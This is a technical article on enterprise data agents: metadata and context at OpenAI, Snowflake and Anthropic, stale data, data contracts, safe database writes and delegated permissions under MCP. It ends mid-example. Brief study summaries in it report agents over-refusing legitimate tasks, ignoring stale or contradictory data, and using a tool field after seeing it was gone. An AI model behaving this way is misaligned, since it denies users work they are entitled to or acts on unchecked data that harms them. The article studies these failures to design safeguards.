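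A company can run a better test than the vendors' on its own data. Anthropic keeps a fixed set of questions with known answers, changes one component at a time and compares the scores. Each run takes about an hour, and Anthropic finds that a few dozen questions per topic are enough. To avoid the weakness in the vendors' tests, the people responsible for the definitions should write them before seeing the test questions.

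## Where an agent learns what a table contains

In June 2026, Snowflake reported that its staff had written metric definitions for fewer than 5% of its 9,685 internal tables, and that most employee questions fell outside that 5%. For the remaining tables, an agent depends on metadata.

### What a data catalog holds

Companies usually keep their metadata in a data catalog, a searchable inventory of their tables. For each table, a catalog typically stores the columns and their types, a description, the owner, the lineage and the time of the last update. Many catalogs also have a glossary of business terms and a statistical profile of each column. Software can collect much of this automatically. For example, Google Cloud's Knowledge Catalog tracks schemas and generates descriptions and profiles, but according to its documentation, valuable business context is often in wikis, code and chat instead.

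Column names are a poor guide to what a table contains. Thoughtworks' *AI-ready data, why and how?* gives the example of a column called `flg_3` that holds the values 1, 2 and 3. These are customer tiers, and 3 means a strategic account, but an agent can't learn this from the table alone.

A clear column name can be more dangerous than an unclear one, because it gives an agent no reason to check what the column contains. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), based on an interview with the head of OpenAI's data platform, describes two tables that look almost identical. Both have a `user_id` column, but only one includes people who weren't logged in. An agent that counts users in the wrong table gets a plausible but wrong number.

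Table names don't help much either. A test collection in *Data.Readme* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 17 tables named "Sales", 29 named "Customers" and 21 named "Country". An agent asked for sales by customer country could choose one table with each name in 17 × 29 × 21 = 10,353 ways. Some of the sales tables cover different regions, some have a row for each order and others a row for each item in an order, and one covers sales of stocks.

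### Six sources of context at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees query company data through an internal agent. When *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) described it in January, the company's data platform had more than 3,500 users and held 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. By May the platform had grown to 1,500 petabytes in 90,000 datasets. The agent is simple, with one general-purpose model, about 13 tools and no special training. Emma Tang, who runs the platform, told VentureBeat that finding the right table is "the biggest problem with this agent". Most of the engineering went into supplying the agent with context, which comes from six sources.

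The first source is table usage, which consists of the schema, the lineage and past queries. The past queries show which tables people usually join. OpenAI initially gave its agent all past queries, but this worked badly because most were one-off explorations. The system now gives the highest rank to queries that power heavily used dashboards, since data scientists usually wrote them and many people rely on them.

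The second source is notes written by the tables' owners, which explain business meaning and known flaws that neither the schema nor past queries would reveal.

The third source is descriptions derived from pipeline code, the programs that build each table from other data. Every night Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads this code and writes down what one row represents, what the table leaves out, how fresh it is and when to use it instead of a similar table. A filter that removes logged-out users, for example, would be visible in the code. Codex works in batches of 100 to 200 tables and needs 5 to 10 minutes per table. If it reads the tables in each batch in parallel and runs one batch at a time, all 90,000 tables would take between 38 and 150 hours, far longer than one night. OpenAI's diagram of the process starts from popular tables, so obscure ones may well lack a description of this kind.

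Company documents are the fourth source. The agent can search Slack, Google Docs and Notion for launches, outages, code names and official metric definitions. In OpenAI's example, a user asked why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services, had dipped in December. The agent attributed the dip to a logging fault that began on November 13, 2025. The old event log had gone empty after the launch of ChatGPT 5.1, so the figures were too low until a newer event became the official source.

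Xu and colleagues present this as a case where company documents helped the agent, and the other sources would probably have helped less. A live query would have shown the fall but not its cause. The pipeline code could have looked correct even though the events it counted had stopped arriving. Without a record of the fault, the agent might have reported that people were losing interest in connectors. The method therefore depends on somebody having documented the incident.

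The fifth source is memory. When a user corrects the agent, or the agent discovers something useful, it offers to save the point for later use. In one case, the agent couldn't filter for a particular experiment because it needed an exact string from the experiment's configuration. Once that string was in memory, the agent no longer had to guess at similar ones. Xu and colleagues also show that, without memory, the agent was still working on a question about daily users of image generation after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it took 1 minute and 22 seconds. This is a single example and doesn't measure accuracy.

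Finally, the agent can run live queries. If a table's description is missing or outdated, the agent inspects the table directly and can consult other systems, such as the pipeline scheduler.

### One description per table

A daily job merges table usage, human notes and code-derived descriptions into a single description of each table. An embedding model then turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. The system compares the vectors and also searches for exact words, then gives the agent the few best-matching descriptions out of 90,000, along with relevant memories and any documents the user is allowed to read.

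Keeping the selection small saves money and seems to improve answers. Tang told VentureBeat that in OpenAI's tests, the agent did better with less context, provided it was accurate and well chosen. *MCI-SQL* (2026) found that removing table descriptions lowered accuracy on BIRD, but so did adding metadata about rows, missing values and table size.

An agent's accuracy also depends on what the notes contain. In *Towards a Context Layer for Self-Improving Data Agents*, Döhmen, Matson and Tigani tested this for MotherDuck on the harder DABStep questions about card fees. Notes on individual columns raised accuracy only from 29.8% to 30.1%, because a note on one column can't express a rule that spans several tables. Putting the full documentation in the prompt raised it to 82.7%. Snowflake's *The Agent Context Layer for Trustworthy Data Agents* (2026) reports that plain-text notes on join keys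 and table grain improved accuracy by 20% in an internal test and cut tool calls by about 39%.

Retrieval by similarity is poor at separating look-alike tables. If two descriptions differ only in whether they mention logged-out users, their vectors will be close, and the agent will probably receive both. Tang says the agent then tends to settle on a table too confidently and start the analysis. OpenAI now prompts the agent to spend longer comparing candidate tables before it starts the analysis.

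Liang and colleagues compare similar tables in advance. For each table, a language model writes questions that the table could answer, searches for other tables that match the questions and ranks the results. If another table outranks the intended one, the two are likely to be confused, so the model records how they differ. The index also lists which tables can be joined or stacked.

With GPT-5.4 and a limit of four steps, agents using this index found exactly the right tables for 74.7% of BIRD questions, compared with 64.5% for agents that had separate descriptions of each table. In a collection three times as large, the scores were 51.7% and 37.6%. A coding agent with no prepared notes and no step limit scored 72.6% on the first collection and 53.0% on the larger one, so an agent that can take enough steps can learn much of what it needs without notes.

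In *Data Agents Need a Map*, Koutras, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that stored notes mainly reduced how much the agent had to read. They merged the Data Agent Benchmark's databases into one collection of 2,854 tables and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 with and without notes on the tables and their relationships. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of 53.2%, but with notes the agent read 21% to 31% fewer tokens (the word fragments by which model use is billed).

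The notes did help with one error that the agent could easily have missed. Only 55% of the account identifiers in a table of support cases matched those in the accounts table, because some had a `#` in front, and a join silently dropped the rest. All three runs that looked up the recorded relationship removed the `#`, compared with one of three runs without the notes.

### Definitions written by people or derived from use

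Anthropic lets a model draft documentation but insists that a person own each definition. Snowflake's Cortex Sense, announced in June 2026, infers what data means from past queries, transformation code and existing dashboards, and refers conflicts it can't resolve to people. Snowflake still recommends hand-made definitions where a company needs governed, consistent answers, so the two companies disagree mostly about other cases.

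Generated definitions did worse than hand-written ones at Anthropic, while Snowflake reports that Cortex Sense raised accuracy on hard internal questions from 24.1% to 86.3%. These results may conflict less than they seem to. Snowflake had measured about 25% accuracy for agents with no context layer, so most of its gain probably shows only that derived context is better than none.

In an early internal comparison, Cortex Sense first matched hand-made definitions and then outperformed them by 10 percentage points, doing better where they were stale or missing. However, Cortex Sense could build on the hand-made definitions, so the test compared people's work with the same work plus automation.

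Baidu's *CoeusBI* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison. Three analysts, working blind, built views of a public database about a student club, and automatically generated views did as well as theirs or slightly better. But that database presumably has few of the ambiguous terms that caused Anthropic's generated definitions to fail.

Automation is much cheaper than having owners do the work. Liang and colleagues paid between 1 and 30 cents per table, depending on the model, which would be roughly $1,000 to $27,000 for 90,000 tables. If owners spent half an hour on each table, the job would take 45,000 hours, or more than 20 working years. Snowflake reports that Cortex Sense cut the cost of a query from $1.76 to $0.59, excluding the initial cost of indexing.

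Automation also has the advantage in coverage, though a less decisive one. Anthropic reduces the number of tables that need defining by maintaining a small set of approved datasets and retiring near-duplicates. That doesn't help with new data, such as Snowflake's example of a pricing plan launched two weeks ago, whose tables nobody has documented. But hardly anyone has queried those tables either, so a system that learns from use would have little to learn from beyond the code.

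Upkeep is the strongest argument for automation. Anthropic saw accuracy on its test questions fall from about 95% to about 65% within a month of launch because the agents' instruction files no longer matched the data. It moved those files into the same code repository as the tables' definitions, and an automated check now flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't also update the files. About 90% of changes to the data model now include such an update. People can evidently keep the files current, but only when updating them is a routine part of changing a table.

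Automation is worst at avoiding old mistakes. Suppose finance began subtracting returns from revenue last month, and the company has 500 saved queries that don't subtract them and three that do. Snowflake ranks conflicting evidence by relevance, authority, popularity and freshness. The old formula, which gives $3.8 million for Product X, would rank higher on popularity, but the new one, which gives $3.5 million, would rank higher on freshness. A definition approved by finance would settle which formula to use.

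Popularity is also becoming a less reliable guide as agents write more of the queries. An unfiltered log of the MotherDuck queries compared earlier would mostly contain agents' attempts, including wrong ones.

Pipeline code is better evidence of what a table contains than past queries are, because the code produces the table. If the code is faulty, though, an agent with an accurate description of it learns only what the faulty table contains. An agent also can't learn from code what a business term should mean. When Snowflake tested Cortex Sense internally, it found dozens of definitions of daily active users, and employees had to explain which team used which. It makes sense to derive table descriptions automatically and have people decide what disputed terms mean.

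### How metadata misleads an agent

An outdated note looks the same as a current one. OpenAI's agent can check a table directly when its information is stale, but it first has to recognize the problem. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change can also invalidate notes with no visible connection to it. If the imaginary company moved the start of its fiscal year to January, every saved note that gave dates for "the third quarter" would become wrong, even though no sales record had changed.

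Koutras and colleagues propose storing links from each note to the data and other notes it depends on, so that a change to one flags the rest. They acknowledge that these links may be incomplete. They would also store each note's origin and a confidence level, because a wrong note does more harm when more tasks reuse it. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) describes a system that refuses to answer when it has too little evidence for what a column means.

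Even up-to-date notes can do harm. Patel and colleagues had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol write its own notes from 12 sample questions in the Data Agent Benchmark, then tested the agent on the remaining questions. A 2.5 KB file aimed at accuracy cost $1.09 to produce and raised the score by 19 percentage points. A 162 KB file about the schema cost $9.60 and reduced exploration, but also modestly lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that the agent may have relied too heavily on the larger file, or that the file fitted the 12 samples too closely. Irrelevant hints had a similar effect in Ma and colleagues' tests.

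Memory adds the risk that one person's mistake reaches everyone. Suppose a sales manager tells the agent that revenue means orders before returns. This definition suits the manager's own reports, but if the agent saves it as a global memory, everyone who asks for Product X's revenue, including the sales director, gets $3.8 million instead of $3.5 million. OpenAI's agent supports both personal and global memories, and users can create and edit them. Xu and colleagues show the agent saving notes on ChatGPT's main metrics to global memory, and they don't mention any approval by the metrics' owners.

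At Anthropic, an agent searches company chat every few hours for phrases such as "that's the wrong table", drafts a one-line fix to the relevant document and sends it to the person responsible for that subject for review.

Döhmen and colleagues propose three levels of trust for saved notes: unverified, validated and endorsed by a person. Their design would merge similar notes from different users and count how many people had independently observed the same thing. That count would be misleading if three analysts had all learned the same false fact from the agent.

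Some companies now have agents maintain the catalog. Apple demonstrated agents that add metadata to its catalog, flag anomalies and write data quality rules, according to *CONTEXT 2025 Highlights*, catalog vendor DataHub's report on its own conference. In December 2025, DataHub's *Building AI Agents You’d Trust in Production* announced tools that let an agent save a complex query and its summary to the catalog for other agents and people to reuse. This avoids repeated work, but it would also spread a wrong query. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) still lists agent-corrected catalogs as future research, for example catalogs where agents flag deprecated tables.

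### Test questions with known answers

OpenAI tests its agent with questions about important metrics, each paired with a "golden" query that a person wrote. The test system runs the agent's query and the golden one, and a grading program compares their SQL and results, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. The tests run continuously during development, so they can catch changes that break previously correct answers. Döhmen and colleagues suggest running similar tests before a personal note becomes company-wide.

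The tests need maintenance as well. Anthropic ties many of its test questions to data from a fixed date so that new records don't change the right answers. It also turns users' corrections into new questions. At first, it released the agent for a subject only after the agent passed about 90% of that subject's tests. Anthropic also learned from the tests when to stop revising the documentation, because after a certain point, three consecutive rounds of intended improvements lowered the score.

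A golden query can contain the same error as the note it is meant to check, especially if one person wrote both. An agent that repeats the error then passes the check. Jin and colleagues found faulty reference answers throughout BIRD, and a company's own answer key probably contains errors too. Anthropic also compares each subject's main metrics with an approved dashboard every day, which catches disagreements between the agent and the dashboard but not errors they share.

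Xu and colleagues don't publish an accuracy figure for OpenAI's agent or any test that removes one source of context at a time, so outsiders can't tell how often the agent is right or which of the six sources contributes most.

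## Keeping stale and invalid data away from agents

An agent can choose the right table and formula and still report an outdated number, because a warehouse holds copies of data that changes elsewhere. Test questions tied to a fixed date won't reveal this, since their correct answers never change.

### Three times that look alike

Suppose the price of Product X rises from $49.99 to $59.99 at 09:00 on Monday. An employee enters the new price in the source pricing system at 11:00, and the data warehouse copies it at 02:00 on Tuesday.

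A column called `updated_at` could hold any of these times. If it holds the time of the change, a price that hasn't changed for a year looks a year out of date. If it holds the load time, last night's copy looks new even when the employee hasn't entered the latest change yet. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend using the load time for freshness checks because it exposes a stalled pipeline without flagging unchanged data, but it doesn't measure the delay before the source recorded the fact.

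The delays between the change and the agent's answer add up:

| Stage | Longest delay in this example |
|---|---|
| An employee enters the new price | 2 hours |
| The change waits for the nightly load | 24 hours |
| The warehouse processes the load | 2 hours |
| The change waits for a nightly rebuild of the search index | 24 hours |
| A cache keeps serving the previous result | 1 hour |
| Total | 53 hours |

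An agent that queries the tables directly skips the search index, so it can still read the old price for up to 29 hours after the change. These limits hold only if every stage runs on time. One failed nightly load adds another 24 hours.

The cache's share of the delay comes from its expiry time, after which it discards a stored result. Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, call expiry times the standard way to keep cached data reasonably fresh, but argue that they are impractical when an application needs very fresh data. Shortening the expiry time from an hour to a minute would barely reduce the delay here, because most of it comes from the nightly load.

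### How often a copy is out of date

The greatest possible age is a worst case. To estimate how often a copy is actually wrong, Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, assume that an item changes at random moments, independently of earlier changes, at an average rate λ. The chance that it hasn't changed by time *t* after a reload is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the copy reloads at a fixed interval *I*, averaging over the interval gives the expected share of time that the copy is current:

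$$\frac{1}{I}\int_0^I e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda I}}{\lambda I}$$

For a price that changes every 30 days on average and a nightly load, λI is 1/30 and the copy is current 98.35% of the time. An agent that quotes prices around the clock would therefore give a stale price in about 165 of every 10,000 quotes. With hourly loads, that falls to about 7. For a stock level that changes ten times a day, the copy would be current only 10% of the time with nightly loads and 82% with hourly ones.

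The formula assumes that a reload takes no time. A processing delay *d* multiplies the result by $e^{-\lambda d}$, so two hours of processing raises the number of stale price quotes from 165 to about 192.

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that changes happen at random on 270 websites over more than four months, and they name data warehouses as another application. Prices change less randomly than web pages. If a company changes its prices at 09:00 on one day in 30 and its agent quotes only during office hours, every quote that day is stale. These make up 3.3% of all quotes, twice the formula's estimate.

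The formula also implies, surprisingly, that when reloads are limited, a company can keep more copies current by reloading every item equally often than by reloading items in proportion to how often they change. In one of Cho and Garcia-Molina's examples, three items change four, three and two times a day, and the system can make nine reloads a day. Reloading each item three times keeps 63.8% of the copies current on average, while reloading them four, three and two times keeps 63.2% current, because extra reloads do little for an item that soon changes again. These averages count every item equally, but a company should care more about a price that an agent quotes a thousand times a day than about one that nobody requests.

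### Data contracts and quarantine

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran write a data contract for prices in the Open Data Contract Standard, a shared file format. A shortened version looks like this:

```yaml
schema:
  - name: product_pricing
    properties:
      - name: product_id
        required: true
        unique: true
      - name: price            # rule: greater than zero
        required: true
      - name: currency         # rule: USD, EUR or GBP
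        required: true
      - name: ingested_at      # when the row was loaded
        required: true
slaProperties:
  - property: latency
    value: 24
    unit: h
    element: product_pricing.ingested_at
```

The first part covers structure and quality. The last part is meant to require a load within the past 24 hours.

Quarantine keeps data that breaks the contract away from agents:

1. New prices arrive in a holding area that agents can't read.
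2. A program checks their structure, quality and freshness against the contract.
3. Prices that pass move to an approved store, which agents can query.
4. Prices that fail go to a queue for a person to review, and the program sends an alert.
5. An agent that finds no approved price replies that it has no current pricing data.

This works well for a price of zero or a missing currency. It works less well for stale data, partly because of a mistake in the contract. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend checking contracts with an open-source program, the Data Contract CLI. But according to Data Contract CLI's *Define your Service Levels*, the program runs time checks only for properties called `freshness` and `retention`. It treats `latency` as documentation and skips it without reporting a failure. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran say the contract's `latency` line would have caught the stale price,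 but the program never checks it.

The mistake is easy to make because Bitol's *Service-Level Agreement (SLA)*, the relevant part of the standard, lists `latency` as "preferred to freshness". Bitol defines latency as the longest time from data generation to availability, which differs from the age of the last load. Renaming the property to `freshness` makes the check run.

Even then, the program checks only the newest timestamp in the table. If a load stops after updating 100 of 10,000 prices, those 100 make the whole table look fresh.

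The freshness check has to run again when an agent reads the data. If the pricing system sends nothing one night, no data reaches the holding area, so step 2 has nothing to reject and the previous night's prices remain in the approved store.

### What a 24-hour limit misses

An agent can quote a stale price even when the freshness check runs properly, although Sadalage and Chandrasekaran claim that their contract prevents this error "by design". Suppose the nightly load finishes at 02:00 and the price rises from $49.99 to $59.99 at 09:00. When a customer asks for the price at 15:00, the load is 13 hours old and passes the check, so the agent quotes $49.99.

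The check would catch a missed load. If the load had failed that night, the data would be 37 hours old at 15:00 and the agent would decline to quote. But if the load ran every night, the check would miss all 165 stale quotes in 10,000.

A stricter limit doesn't make the data newer. With a six-hour limit and the same nightly load, the agent couldn't quote any prices from 08:00 until 02:00 the next morning. It would still quote a wrong price at 07:00 if the price had changed at 03:00.

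To reduce stale quotes, the company has to copy prices more often, have the pricing system send each change as it happens, or let the agent read the pricing system directly. In *Why AI Agents Need a New Data Stack* (Lorica, 2026), Deepti Srivastava, whose company Snow Leopard sells software for direct reading, argues for that option. Her product receives an agent's question, works out which databases hold the answer, and queries them live. Direct reading removes the delay from copying, but it also sends agents' exploratory queries to the systems that run the business. A company can limit that burden by letting agents explore the warehouse and reserving live reads for the few values that an action depends on.

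### Reading again at the moment of action

An agent may spend several minutes planning, so even a value read from the live system can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran advise checking an action's conditions against the live system when the agent acts, regardless of what it read earlier.

A separate check just before the action leaves a small gap in which the value can change. To close it, the database can check and write in a single operation. Suppose a pricing agent reads $49.99 and decides on a 10% discount:

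```sql
UPDATE prices SET price = 44.99
WHERE product_id = 417 AND price = 49.99;
```

If the price has meanwhile risen to $59.99, no row matches and nothing changes.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested such safeguards on 16 kinds of infrastructure task, such as restarting jobs and granting access. They changed the data just before the write, and only some of the changes made the action unsafe.

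| Safeguard | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if the record's version is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the relevant facts still hold | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no check because the researchers timed the changes to happen between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, writes were unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts with the check and up to 66% without it. A company might accept a 0.2% rate for discounts but not for bank transfers.

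The version check blocks too much because any edit to a record changes its version number. It would stop the discount if someone had corrected a typo in the product's description. Checking only the relevant facts avoids this, but it can miss hazards that depend on facts nobody listed. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards missing from their lists, such as an expired approval, and the fact check let all five through. The version check stopped three.

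A quote is harder to protect than a discount because the quote and the price it depends on are usually in different tables. In a similar test, the agent was supposed to delete a file only if no record in another table referred to it. When another program was adding such a record at the same time, a single statement that checked both tables failed in all 100 trials. Making both programs wait for the same lock prevented every failure and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

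The software should also record the version number, rather than leaving that to the language model. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model wrote down, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models copied it wrongly. The models were small, and larger ones would probably copy it more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that.

A blocked agent needs a useful explanation. Agents retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time when the notice reported only a version change and showed a possibly outdated copy, compared with 1.6% when it gave the failed condition and the current value.

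A check against the pricing system cannot detect a change that nobody has entered there, so a live read between 09:00 and 11:00 on Monday still returns $49.99.

### Documents and search indexes

Agents also act on documents, such as refund policies. A search system splits each document into passages and stores a vector for each one in an index, so editing the document doesn't update the index. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent can keep retrieving the old passage and approving refunds requested on day 20.

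*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the safe way to update an index. The system deletes every stored passage from the old document, splits the new text into passages, computes their vectors and adds them to the index. Without the deletion, both versions stay searchable. Even after a correct update, a search system spread over several machines may not return the new passages immediately.

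If the old and new versions of a fact both remain, similarity search can't identify the current one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of two notes, one listing a service's port as 8000 and the other as 8080. Both match a question about the port equally well. In the paper's tests, using similarity to distinguish contradictions from repetitions never exceeded 0.67 precision, so about a third of the automatic updates would have been mistakes. The paper instead proposes a fixed rule that a newer fact replaces an older one about the same property of the same thing. This rule suits port numbers better than paragraphs of policy, and it fails when someone records an old fact late. For example, if an employee enters last month's price today, the rule treats it as the current price.

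Retrieving an outdated document can be worse than retrieving nothing. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) collects 317 recommendations in medicine, law, software and platform policy that authorities later reversed, and shows that an outdated document can make a model abandon an answer it gets right without retrieval.

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran would apply the same 24-hour rule to documents, measured from the last successful rebuild of the index. This catches a stopped indexer, but it can miss a document updated since the rebuild, although they claim it catches both. A policy that changes at 09:00 after a 02:00 rebuild still passes at 15:00, just as the price did. If each passage carries its document's version number, the agent's software can compare that number with the original's before the agent relies on the passage.

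### Whether agents notice

These safeguards matter partly because agents can't tell that data is old if nobody gives them its date. In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) had agents order stock at prices that looked normal but were sometimes stale or otherwise wrong. About 60% of the bad prices led to orders that raised costs materially, and the agents flagged none of them. The rate was about the same for four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, although the most expensive cost about 15 times as much as the cheapest.

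In an early trial, an agent that wasn't told how to calculate the best order did the task badly. Stale prices caused it no losses because its orders hardly depended on the price.

A program that could read each record's date caught all 100 stale records in one test, while a checker that saw only the values caught none. Better judgment would hardly have helped the second checker, since a price of $49.99 contains no clue to its age. But the date checker had no rule for a change of units, such as a price per box recorded as a price per item. Those errors caused most of the avoidable losses, so the date checker didn't reduce the total.

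Agents that do see a date often ignore it. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) replaced tool results with faulty ones and tested five agent setups on ten scenarios for each type of fault. On average, the agents handled 8.6 of the ten timeouts properly, but only 5.0 of the stale results and 5.2 of the contradictory ones. Asked for India's current population, three of the five reported the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion as current, although the result included the year. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the score on timeouts from three to ten, but no remedy raised the score on stale data above four. Mazumder and Lia wrote the stale-data scenarios themselves and treat these findings as a hypothesis.

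Agents also need to judge when to look something up again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on conversations in which the user returned after a short or long gap and asked about something the agent had already looked up. The researchers kept 3,016 cases in which human judges clearly agreed on whether the agent should check again. Random guessing would match the judges 50% of the time, and no model matched them more than 65% of the time, even with a timestamp on every message.

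Timestamps made most models check more often, whether or not they needed to. A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect. Detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and further training greatly improved several small models. These models are old now. An agent that looks up a price again unnecessarily at least doesn't harm the customer.

Experience can make agents less careful. In *Experience Rot* (November 2026), agents used a tool whose interface had sometimes changed since an earlier task. When the meaning of a number had changed, agents without experience consulted the documentation in 70% of runs. Agents that had used the tool before did so in at most 6%, whether or not their experience was still valid. One of them noticed that a field was missing from the current description but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before. Agents that read back the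 result of their action recovered.

*STALE* (2026), which used 400 scenarios about a user's changing circumstances, likewise found that an agent can recognize a memory as outdated and still fail to act on the new fact. The models also tended to accept a question's assumption that the old fact was true.

Contradictory sources give an agent a clearer warning, but it often proceeds anyway. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one version and stop or ask for clarification in the other, and it passes only if it handles both correctly. In one pair, a file was labeled 2024 while the official register listed 2025. Seventeen models passed an average of 28% of the pairs with conflicting evidence, the lowest score of eight categories. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent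 had seen it in a tool's result.

Correcting bad data helps more than flagging it. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), three systems answered questions about 154 flawed tables. The systems were 39 to 59 percentage points more accurate when the errors had already been repaired than when they were only marked.

### What strict checks cost

Suppose one nightly load fails and the prices are 36 hours old. If each price changes every 30 days on average, 4.9% of them are now wrong. A strict 24-hour limit blocks them all, including about 95 correct prices for every five wrong ones. That is worthwhile if the agent is about to approve a $2.4 million letter of credit, but not if a stale quote costs $10 and a refusal loses the sale. For prices, a live lookup of the product is better than refusing or guessing.

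A limit that matches the load interval also causes false alarms. If one night's load finishes at 02:00 and the next at 02:10, a 24-hour limit blocks every price for ten minutes. A 26-hour limit would avoid this and still catch a missed load by early morning.

Quarantining individual rows can make totals wrong. Suppose the contract for the `orders` table accepts only US dollars, euros and pounds, and the company starts selling in Canada. The check holds back $0.1 million of Product X's fiscal third-quarter sales, and an agent reports revenue of $3.4 million instead of $3.5 million. Every remaining row is valid, so nothing looks wrong. Rejecting the whole table would avoid the false total, but a single bad row could leave the sales director without an answer. A reasonable compromise is to return the total with the number of rows held back.

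The worse a company's data is, the more of it a strict gate would block. Besanson cites a 2017 article in *Harvard Business Review* that found a critical error in 47% of newly created records. At that rate, a gate that stopped every record with a critical error would withhold nearly half of new records.

Leaders' opinions are a poor guide to whether their data is ready for AI. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran cite a 2026 survey of 505 data and analytics leaders by Drexel University and Precisely, which sells data-quality software. In it, 87% believed their data was ready for AI and 43% named data readiness as the biggest barrier to getting value from AI, so at least 30% must have given both answers. A leader could consistently think that the data is good enough and still the weakest part of the project, though Sadalage and Chandrasekaran read the results as overconfidence. They also cite a KPMG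 survey of 2,145 leaders in which nearly half reported that AI's costs exceed its benefits, but that finding doesn't measure data readiness.

For data that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, Sadalage and Chandrasekaran suggest combining freshness, completeness and consistency into a score and sending anything below a threshold to a person. The threshold might be 90% for pricing and 70% for an internal FAQ. They admit that nobody has settled how to calculate such a score, and they advise starting with a simple rule that any breach of the contract goes to a person.

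Agents that stop more readily also refuse work they should do. In the paired tasks of Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 held back in 79.0% of the cases where it should have, but completed only 76.5% of the tasks it should have done. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the tasks it should have done, but held back in only 43.6% of the cases where it should have.

Checks that let an agent correct its work can reduce both wrong and missing answers. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent whose software checks its steps as it works and sends problems back for revision. On 1,054 tasks, it gave 289 wrong answers without warning, compared with 405 for an earlier agent, and failed to answer 24 times, compared with 84.

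## Whose permissions an agent uses

Even an up-to-date, correct figure can reach someone who shouldn't see it. This depends largely on which login the agent uses to query the data warehouse.

### One request, two designs

Suppose the imaginary company lets regional sales managers see only their own region's orders. The manager for Germany asks an agent for Product X's third-quarter revenue by customer.

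In the first design, the agent logs in with its own service account, which can read every table because the agent has to serve every user. The warehouse returns customers in every country, with a total of $3.5 million. It can't apply the manager's restriction because it can't identify which user made the request. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) explains that a database has this problem when it receives every request through one shared account.

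With delegated access, the agent sends the same SQL, but the login identifies the manager. The warehouse applies the regional restriction and returns only the German customers, with a total of $0.6 million.

| | Service account | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Every order, and any other table the account can read | German orders, and anything else the manager may read |
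| Total for Product X | $3.5 million | $0.6 million |
| What the access log records | The data agent's account read `orders` | The manager for Germany read `orders` through the data agent |

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran note that "the service account" is almost no answer when a regulator asks who accessed a customer's data. A log with only the user's name would also be incomplete, because it would look as if the user had typed the query. Mangtani, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Governance in the World of Agents* that Meta adds an agent identifier to the user's credential, so other systems can identify both the person who asked and the agent that acted.

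Delegated access can still give an agent far too much. A database administrator may be able to read almost everything, and an agent answering the administrator's question about Product X doesn't need payroll records. The principle of least privilege limits access to what a task requires. Combining the two ideas gives

$$\text{access} = \text{person's permissions} \cap \text{agent's permissions} \cap \text{what the task needs}$$

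Short-lived credentials also limit how long an agent has access. In Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's example, an agent that must check one customer against a sanctions list gets a token that works only for that check and expires after five minutes. A stolen permanent key, by contrast, works until someone cancels it.

### How permissions travel through MCP

OpenAI's data agent uses delegated access, which Xu and colleagues call "strictly pass-through". The term is confusing because the MCP specification forbids something called token passthrough. A token is a piece of text that proves to a server what its holder may do. OpenAI passes on the person's permissions, whereas MCP forbids a server to forward the token itself. A request that follows the rules goes like this:

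1. The manager logs in and approves the agent's access, and the agent receives a token for the company's MCP server.
2. The MCP server checks that the token is meant for that server and rejects any other.
3. The MCP server obtains a separate token for the warehouse.
4. The warehouse checks the second token and runs the query with the permissions attached to it.

The third step determines which design the company has. If the second token identifies the manager, the agent has delegated access. If the server uses its own stored key, everyone gets the service account's access, regardless of how they logged in at the first step. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token from the warehouse's own authorization system, but the token doesn't have to identify the manager.

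Stored keys were common in late 2025. A blog post by peteski22 (2025), *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, listed the setup instructions for several official MCP servers. Grafana's asked for a service account token, Stripe's for a secret key, and GitHub's for a personal token, which, unlike the other two, belongs to a specific person. peteski22 blames the specification of the time, which forbade servers to forward tokens but provided no standard way to get the second token they needed.

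The ban is justified because, according to the Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* (2025), forwarding can bypass controls such as rate limits and leave a server unable to tell apart the programs calling it.

A product's use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reveals little about its access control. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and servers that run as local programs take their credentials from the computer's settings. Where a server supports authorization, an agent should start with the few permissions it needs. If a later call requires more, the server names the missing permission and the agent can request it.

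### Row filters and column masks

A row filter limits which records a person can see. For the German manager, the warehouse treats the agent's query as if it had one more condition:

```sql
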